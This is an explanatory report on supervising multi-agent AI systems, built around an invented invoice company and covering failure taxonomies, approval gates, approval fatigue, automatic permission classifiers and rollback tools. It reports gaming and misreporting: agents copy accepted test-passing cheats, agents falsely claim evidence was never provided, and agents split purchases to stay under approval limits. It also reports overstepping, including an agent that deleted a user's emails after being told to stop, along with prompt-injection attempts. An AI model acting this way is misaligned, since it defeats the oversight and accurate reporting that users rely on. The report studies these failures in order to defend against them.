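When an agent summarizes its work, the language model may leave out or invent things, as it can in any other text. The log of the agent's actions is a different kind of evidence, because the software around the model records them as they happen. Passi and Singh warn that agents' explanations of their own steps can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and conclude that builders shouldn't leave the audit to the agent.

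*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) describes an agent working on an antitrust case that listed an expert's report among the documents it had not reviewed because nobody had provided them. Another agent had the report, but the first had never contacted that agent. A person reading only the final document could not have told this false statement from a real gap in the evidence or a deliberate lie.

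Software can do part of the checking by comparing the agents' reports with the log. If the orchestrator reports that the agents compared 360 invoices with their delivery records, but the log shows that they fetched only 352 records, eight comparisons have no support. This test would miss the error with the chairs because the matching agent did fetch that record, so somebody also has to compare a sample of invoices with the contents of their delivery records. Logs can also be incomplete, and Shekkizhar and colleagues note that the gaps can make it look as if an agent made up an action that it actually took.

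### What goes wrong between agents

A supervisor can't look for a mistake in just one place when several agents share the work. Information can be lost when one agent hands work to another, and agents that work correctly can spread an error that began elsewhere. Sometimes the problem comes from how the agents affect one another, even though no single agent has made a mistake.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the best-known classification of these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They studied 150 traces closely, derived 14 types of failure in three categories, and used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that autonomous systems always need human judgement somewhere, links each category to a place where a person could check the work.

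| Category | Where to check | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | The task and role given to each agent | The matching agent's instructions don't mention damaged goods |
| Misalignment between agents | The handovers | The matching agent leaves the damage out of its message |
| Task verification | The test for finished work | The company checks that the payment equals the invoice, but not that the goods were usable |

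About a third of the failures were breakdowns between agents, according to Reid and colleagues. The agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, drifted from the task, or contradicted their own stated reasoning in what they did. These agents are old by now, so the proportions may have changed.

The payment for the chairs fits all three categories, so it is hard to name a single cause. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts read logs of failed runs and identified the agent most responsible and the step where it went wrong. They marked the cases they were unsure of and discussed them until they agreed. Automating this work is also difficult. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal, and that language models used as judges can disagree about the cause.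 *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that most automatic diagnosis methods also work from traces without using the pattern of who communicates with whom.

Shekkizhar and colleagues extended the study of failures to agents that work for different people or organisations, using much newer models. Their work is relevant to the invoice company because, although the company runs all five of its own agents, a supplier's agent may reply to its emails. The researchers found 20 types of failure in more than 2,500 recorded runs. Agents often contacted one another only if the task's wording prompted them to, and lead agents routinely submitted their work before the others had replied. An alert for unanswered requests would catch these early submissions.

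More worryingly, no agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though some repeated a calculation. If the company wants the payments agent to question "delivery confirmed", it apparently has to build that check into the workflow.

### Failures inside one organisation

A system of several agents can fail even when one company controls all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) identify six ways this can happen in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They illustrate each with an invented case.

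*Cascading failures* begin when one agent makes an error and the others build on it. In one example, an agent misreads the format of a number, and other agents buy materials, reschedule a factory's work and book trucks for an order of the wrong size. *Communication failures* can happen even when every statement is true. In another example, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is fragile but no longer in danger. The agent that handles public announcements takes this to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes another blackout.

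Two of the failures make agreement between agents poor evidence that they are right. In a *monoculture*, agents built on similar models make the same mistakes. With *conformity bias*, an agent adopts an error because others have already stated it. Using different models helps only partly. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A supervisor who sees that three agents approved an invoice should therefore ask whether they examined separate evidence.

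The last two are *deficient theory of mind* and *mixed motives*. An agent with a deficient theory of mind doesn't account for what other agents know or will do. For example, one agent orders a large stock of games consoles while another raises their price so far that nobody buys them. Mixed motives arise when agents' instructions give them conflicting targets. For example, an agent that must keep shelves full splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 because another agent requires approval for any purchase above $10,000.

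The invoice company could face the same problem if it told one agent to pay quickly and another to limit spending. Each purchase or payment would look acceptable on its own, so to notice the pattern, the supervisor would need a view that groups payments by supplier and shows how many fall just below €5,000.

These cases show how failures could happen but not how often they do. Controlled experiments have since shown one kind of group behaviour in large numbers.

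### Experiments on cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and fixed each experiment's design and main measures in advance.

Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited agents from bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

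When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, which the software had labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no one to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the software accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not receive it.

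Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they had seen carried no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

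In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating also carried over when agents went straight on to a second problem, where 70% of those previously shown an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

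Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models and two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Choosing a model that did well here doesn't guarantee that it will resist copying cheats elsewhere. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is still unknown how readily agents would copy improper shortcuts in accounting.

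Even so, the results undermine a natural way of supervising agents, which is to test each one alone and then inspect its work separately. Testing a single agent would have found cheating in 7% of cases without revealing the 94% rate. Searching for identical submissions would not help either, since every cheating agent wrote original code in the experiment where Vaid examined this.

Suppose the invoice company runs ten copies of the matching agent, and its software clears any invoice whose delivery field contains a number. One copy can't find a delivery record, so it enters the invoice number instead. The software marks the case as cleared, and the other copies can read it and may do the same. A supervisor who checks the copies one by one may correct what looks like a typing error. By comparing them, the supervisor can see the same shortcut appearing in one copy after another and look for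 the case where it began.

The company should then correct the shared record as well as the payment. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and getting warnings to the team before that point. The software could look up an invoice's delivery number in the warehouse's own system before marking the invoice as cleared. Deleting a rejected shortcut from the record also seems sensible, but the experiments didn't test whether that stops it from spreading.

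### Whether better displays are enough

People who build and study these systems agree that raw logs are inadequate, but they disagree about how much a better display can achieve. Part of the problem is that "transparency" has no settled meaning in this field, as Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) observed in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* after interviewing 13 people who build and use multi-agent systems.

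On the optimistic view, supervisors mainly need the right information in the right form. Laurynas Adomaitis of RISE, a Swedish research institute, compares them to leaders who can't read every email in their organisation but still make decisions from patterns, signals and experience. Adomaitis wants "control rooms" that make the right things visible. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) proposes telling users how the agents work together, for example whether one agent supplies evidence to another or can publish without a person's approval. Ideally, users would get this explanation before the run, while they can still change the agents' roles.

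*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that making automated systems more transparent tends to improve people's situation awareness and performance. But the effects vary between tasks, and some displays require more mental effort.

Sceptics think a display can make people feel in control without giving them control. Passi, in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, argues that effective oversight of agents is currently infeasible, partly because of the gap between the goal a person sets, the plan an agent makes from it and what the agent then does, and partly because the agent's work is hard to observe. Passi and Singh add that builders tend to display whatever the software makes easily available. A scrolling log is easy to provide but does little to help a person notice that an agent has kept false information.

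Jeremiah Bohr argues in *Coordination transparency* that tools designed to explain individual outputs are aimed at the wrong thing when the outcome arises from coordination among machines. Bohr calls the result a "governance illusion", in which the interface suggests control while the agents coordinate in ways no one can effectively control. The proposed remedy combines logs of the interactions between agents, live monitoring of how they coordinate, points where people can intervene, and limits on what the agents may do.

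Two of those four parts are displays or material for displays, so the sceptics aren't against better tools. Passi and Singh want displays that show a few cues people can act on, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists design changes that would support an overseer's thinking. The two sides still disagree about whether information is the main thing supervisors lack. The sceptics' answer is more persuasive, because a person also needs time to interpret a display and the means to act on it.

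An experiment with 36 people suggests that interpretation alone is a serious obstacle. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without producing an error. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden faults. Some ran only generic checks that could not expose the fault, and others misread evidence of it. The experiment involved one agent and didn't test a better display, so it doesn't settle the dispute. But it suggests that a display should help people choose a check that could prove the agent wrong, such as comparing the delivery record with the message about it.

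Whether a supervisor can act on a warning depends on how much time the workflow allows. Suppose the invoice company installs a display that flags the missing damage report one second after the matching agent sends its message, but the payments agent releases the €4,200 within the same minute. Unless the software holds the payment until someone has looked at the warning, the supervisor will probably understand what went wrong only after the money has gone.

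## Placing approvals where people will really review them

The payment for the broken chairs went out within a minute, too soon for anyone to act on a warning. A company can make the software wait by adding an *approval gate*, a point at which the workflow stops until a person permits an action. The company in our invented example already has two, one for invoices over €5,000 and one for changes to bank details. Together they send the supervisor 44 requests on a typical day, and they protect the company only if the supervisor still reads the last few requests.

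### How a gate works

An approval gate belongs in the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. When an agent attempts an action that is on a restricted list, the harness holds the action and sends a person an approval request. If the person approves, the harness carries out exactly the action in the request. If the person refuses, the harness notifies the agent, which can give up or propose something else. If nobody answers, the action stays on hold.

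Telling an agent to ask for approval doesn't guarantee that it will. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop.

Even an approval gate that the agent can't bypass guarantees only that someone clicks a button. It gives the overseer causal power, but not the knowledge or attention to use that power well.

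### Why people approve without reviewing

People pay less attention as they approve more requests, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. These answers are self-reported, so people probably review requests less carefully than the figures suggest.

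About three-quarters of respondents did check more carefully when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This extra care doesn't help when a dangerous request looks routine.

Asking a person to approve an action often doesn't lead to a real review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, many of them to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

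The third problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a proposal if they see it before forming their own view. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, measured how far experts defer to an agent. Fifty analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data each completed an analysis with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would argue for, as strongly as it honestly could. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

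Both options were defensible, so these analysts weren't making mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how often they would follow an agent into a mistake, but it is relevant to decisions like which of two suppliers to pay on Friday. The supervisor may approve the agents' choice, mistake it for their own, and give the agents' reasons for it.

### Anthropic's August 2026 figures

The most detailed data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. That August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Users rejected 39% of requests to approve a whole plan. About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands,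 and a quarter of interactive sessions started with no prompts at all.

By itself, a 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 999, only one fewer than someone who approves them all without reading. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. The figure for plans is also hard to interpret, since people may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they noticed a danger. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command.

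In another Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

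Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers refused six of the 116 that it missed, which raised the total to 943 (89.6%), a gain of about half a percentage point. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16. The commands that got past the check therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise as well.

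This calculation assumes that people would review as they did in the experiment. They might read more closely if they saw only the few cases that a check couldn't settle, or less closely if they knew that a check had already passed a command. The experiment didn't test either arrangement.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, and fatigue can't explain most of those approvals. A company that just cuts the number of requests should therefore expect only a modest improvement.

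The exact figures warrant caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default setting. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a month's work would presumably take more care. But such developers would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the check, so the check probably does outperform people on requests of this kind.

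The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, people who choose manual approval may do riskier work, and flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

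### What the automatic check sees and misses

Auto mode allows some kinds of action by rule, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to a classifier, a language model that only allows or blocks them. The classifier's first stage is fast and errs towards blocking, and its second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. When Anthropic tested the classifier in March on 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. At those rates, a similar check on the invoice company's 2,400 daily actions would raise 204 false alarms a day with the first stage alone and about ten with both.

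The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the agent's tool results, because attackers can hide instructions in them. Adding these inputs made the classifier perform worse on cases where agents had exceeded their instructions.

When an orchestrator delegates a task to another agent, that agent has only the orchestrator's instruction to go on, so every task looks authorised to it. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the orchestrator hands out the task, while the software can still compare the task with what the person asked for, and again when the results come back. The invoice company needs the same comparison, because an orchestrator's instruction to pay an invoice isn't evidence that any person wanted to pay it.

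The classifier is weakest where authority is unclear. In March it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an early version of Claude Code's auto mode, used 128 scenarios in which the user's aim was clear but the proper scope or risk was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the check let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of those actions were changes to files, which the classifier never saw. Anthropic has since strengthened the check. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial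 cases, its miss rate on such cases fell from 12% to 7%. The 81% comes from deliberately difficult tasks and an old version, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use today. But office workers often give vague instructions, so a company should test a check on its own vague cases before relying on it.

### Bad reviewers or bad requests

Anthropic concluded that an automatic check should replace most permission requests. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that security specialists also want to rely less on human approval as companies deploy thousands of agents.

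In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe. But Willison points out that auto mode's check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation. In one outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with planted instructions succeeded while auto mode was on. Willison doubts that any such check could catch an agent installing a harmless-looking package that then steals data, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

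*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues instead that current agents are badly designed for the people who have to oversee them, though it doesn't reply directly to the August study. The same person has to pursue their own goal, judge each step and foresee its consequences, using whatever the agent shows them. On this view, the low score of Anthropic's testers shows that people review badly when they get isolated commands in the middle of other work, but not that they would do so under better conditions.

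Yan's experiment used better approval requests, which described each action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How the agent got permission | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
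|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passed on only the actions it wouldn't allow itself | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | About 40% |

People in the first group blocked far more than the 13.6% blocked in Anthropic's experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Yan's participants had many more reasons to refuse and saw only 18 requests. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless, and a participant who approved the lounge pass may have wanted it. Still, this result makes it hard to argue that people approve nearly everything regardless of what the request looks like.

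Yan's results also suggest that reducing the number of requests is not enough. In the second group, the model correctly passed all seven unrequested actions to people for review, but they still approved almost half of them, even with only ten requests to read. The third group did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the software asked them about. Every action involving private data was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything the user had requested, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

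Anthropic seems to be right that, for frequent, low-level requests, an automatic check is more reliable than a person judging command after command, at least when the danger is visible in the command itself. The case for automatic checks is much weaker for rare decisions that depend on knowledge the software lacks. The testers had no such knowledge to draw on, such as a promise made to a supplier, and no one to phone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that a business depends on. The two sides therefore disagree less than the argument suggests, and the remaining question is which requests a person should review and how to present them.

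### Fewer decisions, with more to judge

The difference between plans and single commands is a reason to ask people about larger units of work. A supervisor who approves 15 payments as a batch can notice patterns that no single request would show, such as three invoices from one supplier in a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. The batch shouldn't cover the whole job, though. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. Batching also means that one careless click can release all 15 payments, so the person must be able to take out any item and decide on it separately.

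Each approval request should give the reason for the action, its consequences and at least one alternative. "Approve or reject?" makes approval easier because rejection creates work. A choice between paying in full, paying in part and waiting makes the person think about what should happen. At important moments, the software might also prompt the person to state what assumption the approval depends on. This takes time, and people may dislike software that makes them think, so it suits a dozen decisions a day better than several hundred.

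But an agent's reasons can mislead a reviewer as easily as inform them. If developers later train agents on which requests people approved, the agents may learn to write smooth summaries that tired reviewers accept. The facts in a request should therefore come from a source other than the agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for much the same reason. A reviewer usually needs to know why the agent proposes something, but can read that after looking at the delivery record.

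The strictest approach is to have people record their own judgement before they see the agent's proposal. This prevents them from anchoring on the proposal and leaves evidence of how often the agent changed someone's mind. People may still defer to the agent, however. In the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other side. A company that finds many switches in its records can ask whether the agents had new facts or only good arguments.

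Finally, some actions should never get automatic approval. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, recommends keeping a short list of these, cutting the number of other requests, and having a different system make a second check. For example, Claude Code's check never approves sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Doing a task requires more thought than approving it, and two of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees leaned towards making risky changes themselves. One preferred to carry out any justified deletion personally, and another would probably do the same with changes to system settings.

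Neely also defends gates in the early weeks of a workflow, when people learn what the agents do by reading everything. It is hard to know when to stop. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Both can be right if the software only proposes the rule and the person considers it later, away from the queue, with a few of the approved cases on screen.

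### New gates for the invoice company

In the invented company's first design, the supervisor spends four minutes on each of 44 separate requests. Suppose one of them reads: "Pay invoice 2291, €9,600. Status: matched. Approve?" The supervisor can learn nothing from this except that the agents want to pay. A better request would look like this:

| Item (invented example) | What the supervisor sees | Where it comes from |
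|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 12 laptops, €9,600 | The supplier's document |
| Order | 12 laptops at €800 | Purchasing system |
| Delivery | 10 received | Warehouse system |
| Account | Unchanged, confirmed by phone in 2024 | Record of bank-detail checks |
| Effect | The money leaves at 16:00 and may be hard to recover | Payment software |
| Options | Pay €9,600, pay €8,000 for the ten laptops, or hold | Fixed list |

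The payment software fetches these facts directly from the company's systems, so the supervisor can see that two laptops are missing even if the matching agent makes a mistake. The supervisor picks an option before seeing the agents' recommendation, which is to pay in full because the supplier has promised to deliver the missing laptops next week. The supervisor may then change the decision, and the software records both the first choice and the final one.

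Handling every large invoice this way would take too long, so the company has its payment software compare all 40 with the order, the delivery record, the confirmed account and the supplier's usual amounts. This is ordinary software that doesn't share a model with the agents. Suppose 30 invoices pass and ten don't.

| Gate (invented example) | How the supervisor decides | Daily time |
|---|---|---|
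| 30 large invoices that pass every comparison | Two batches of 15, with the most unusual first | 2 × 20 = 40 minutes |
| 10 large invoices that fail one | Individually, with the supervisor's own judgement first | 10 × 8 = 80 minutes |
| 4 changes to bank details | A phone call, after which the supervisor enters the account number | 4 × 10 = 40 minutes |

The supervisor now makes 16 decisions in 160 minutes, instead of 44 in 176. Random samples take another 40 minutes and the agents' questions take 24, for a total of 224. That leaves 16 of the day's 240 minutes for a break or a difficult case. The supervisor still won't have enough time at the end of the month, when twice as many large invoices would increase review time at the three gates to 280 minutes.

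For bank details, the supervisor now makes the usual call, asks for the account number and types it in, instead of approving a number that an agent has copied from an email. If the typed number differs from the one in the email, the software blocks the change. A tired supervisor could still skip the call and copy the number from the email, so the company might also require the name of the person who answered.

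Only a person may approve a change of bank details, a first payment to a new supplier, or any change to the agents' permissions or to the gates themselves, though an automatic check may still refuse them. First payments need a person because, in the earlier fraud, every invoice from the invented firm was below €5,000 and so never reached a gate. Two first payments a day, at eight minutes each, would use up the 16 spare minutes.

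The batches remain the weakest point, because a supervisor may be tempted to approve 15 invoices quickly when all of them have passed a comparison. The software could require the supervisor to open three randomly chosen delivery records before the approval button works. The company could also occasionally plant an error to see whether the supervisor catches it. Neither measure would reliably stop a single well-made fraud, so the block on unconfirmed accounts and the weekly cap for each supplier have to stay in place whatever the supervisor approves.

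A refusal needs as much care as an approval. If the supervisor rejects a payment of €9,600 and the agents see only "rejected", they may submit two payments of €4,800, each below the approval threshold. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. The supervisor should therefore be able to reply "pay nothing on this order until the laptops arrive", and the payment software should then block every payment on the order until they do, however the agents divide the invoice.

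## Interrupting, correcting and stopping agents while they run

An approval gate holds a payment until someone decides on it, but most of the invented company's payments are too small to need approval. If the supervisor finds a fault in those payments, the agents are already running and some of the money may already have been sent. The supervisor then needs an *intervention*, which is any human act that changes a run in progress.

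### Five kinds of intervention

Stopping an agent is often the wrong intervention, even though it is the most familiar one. A supervisor who wants ten minutes to look at a strange invoice needs to pause the agent, and one who spots a wrong figure needs to correct it without losing the rest of the day's work.

| Intervention | Invented example | What the workflow needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold all payments while checking a strange invoice | A way to hold every agent and every waiting action without losing their place |
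| Correct | Replace "full match" with "five chairs broken" | A record of which agents used the wrong result |
| Redirect | Pay small suppliers first from now on | New instructions for every agent, and cancellation of tasks assigned under the old ones |
| Undo | Restore a supplier's old bank details | A saved earlier state, and a list of effects that restoring it won't reverse |
| Stop | End the run after a suspected fraud | A stop that reaches every agent and queued action, and leaves complete records |

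Redirecting agents is a form of steering. It resembles editing a plan before work starts, except that the agents have already done some of the work under the old plan.

A single message can correct an agent working alone, but when several agents work together, the mistake has usually spread to others before anyone corrects it. When the matching agent reported a full match for the broken chairs, three other agents relied on that report. Correcting only the matching agent would leave the payments agent with the incorrect report.

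Stopping agents has the same difficulty. Suppose the company's stop button halts only the orchestrator. No agent receives a new invoice, but the payments agent already has 40 in its queue. If it pays one every ten seconds, money keeps leaving for nearly seven minutes. Meanwhile, the correspondence agent keeps answering emails. It is safer to put the stop in the payment software, the mail server and the supplier database, because every consequential action has to pass through them. If these systems refuse all requests from the agents, they block those actions even when an agent hasn't received the order to stop.

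An abrupt stop can cause damage. If the payments agent has sent a payment but hasn't yet recorded it, the invoice will look unpaid after a restart and the company may pay twice. The software should finish or cancel each action completely before it halts, and list whatever it could not complete.

### Gaining time with a hold

Suppose the company sends the day's 400 payments in one run, one every ten seconds, which would take about 67 minutes. If a fault appears at the start and the supervisor notices it after five minutes, 30 payments will already have gone out. A faster stop button would hardly help, because the delay was in noticing the fault.

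A hold helps much more. The payment software could accept each payment but wait 30 minutes before sending it to the bank. After five minutes, all 30 payments would still be in the company's hands. In general,

payments gone = (time until the stop − length of the hold) / time between payments,

or none if the hold is longer. If the supervisor took 40 minutes to notice, the agents would have entered 240 payments. Sixty would have gone, and the company could still cancel the other 180.

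Unlike a gate, a hold releases the payment if nobody acts, so the stop has to cancel held payments as well as halt the agents. Otherwise, the 30 faulty payments will still go out half an hour later. The hold should also count down only while someone is on duty. The supervisor works four hours a day, and a hold that starts as they leave would otherwise run out before anyone could check the payment.

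A half-hour delay rarely matters for an invoice, though it might if a supplier won't ship until the money arrives. The larger weakness is that a hold gives people time to stop a payment but doesn't alert them to a problem. The company should compare payments with goods accepted before the hold expires, because a comparison at the end of the day would only show losses that had already happened.

### Effects that nobody can undo

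Once an action has taken effect outside the company's systems, restoring those systems to an earlier state no longer reverses it. Someone has to take a further action to repair the damage, and that may fail.

| Effect (invented example) | Can the company restore the earlier state? | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier record changed | Yes, if the database keeps old versions | – |
| A payment entered but on hold | Yes, by cancelling it | – |
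| A payment sent | No | Ask the bank to recall it |
| A letter accepting broken chairs | No | Send a correction, which the supplier may dispute |
| One supplier's prices sent to another | No | Very little |

A company can make such a list before it starts the workflow, and put holds or gates on the actions near the bottom.

Irreversible actions may be rare on average. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. But almost half of the actions examined were in software engineering, and the estimate relied on Claude's judgment of each action separately. In the invented company, releasing a payment is one of the six steps for an ordinary invoice, so about one action in six is at least hard to reverse.

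### Rewinding a run with AGDebugger

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for going back to the point where a run went wrong. The researchers had interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who wanted to retry a failed run from the last point where it was making progress. At the time, testing any change to the agents meant restarting from the beginning.

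The tool, AGDebugger, works with agents that communicate only through a central message queue, so a person can pause the whole team in one place. The person can let the queue run, release one message at a time, or send a new message to one agent or all of them. Before an agent processes any message, AGDebugger saves the state of every agent. To rewind, the person chooses an earlier message and can edit it. AGDebugger then restores the states saved before that message and continues in a new session, keeping the old one for comparison.

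AGDebugger restores an agent's earlier state only approximately. For an agent that browses the web, it saves the page address and the position on the page, but not everything in the browser's memory. It also can't return the website to an earlier state or take back an email. Epperson and colleagues conclude that developers need safeguards such as checks before any irreversible action.

Rewinding can create a new error in live work. Suppose the supervisor rewinds the invoice for the chairs to 10:03 and edits the matching agent's message to say that five arrived broken. The agents run again and pay €2,450, the correct amount for the seven good chairs. But the bank already sent €4,200 the first time, and the restored agents have no record of it, so the company has now paid €6,650 in total. To prevent this, the payment software needs its own record of the payments made on each invoice, which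 no rewind can alter.

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two questions that a team of five agents had answered wrongly, including how many times a baseball player had batted in 1977. Six people first looked for the errors, reading for about ten minutes before they tried an edit. They described the errors equally well with a simpler version of the tool that couldn't rewind. An agent making a payment every ten seconds would make 60 payments in those ten minutes, which is a good reason to pause the agents before diagnosing the error.

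Eight other people then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, and two succeeded. Of the group's 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort a table before reading it. The rest simplified an instruction or changed the plan. Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Later edits often had little effect, perhaps because the agents were still influenced by everything they had already written to one another.

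The participants gave rewinding an average rating of 4.9 out of 5, even though most of them failed. They valued it for showing how the agents behaved, which is useful but not the same as being able to correct them. Several couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. A language model can respond differently to the same message, so one better result may be luck. Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating an edit to check.

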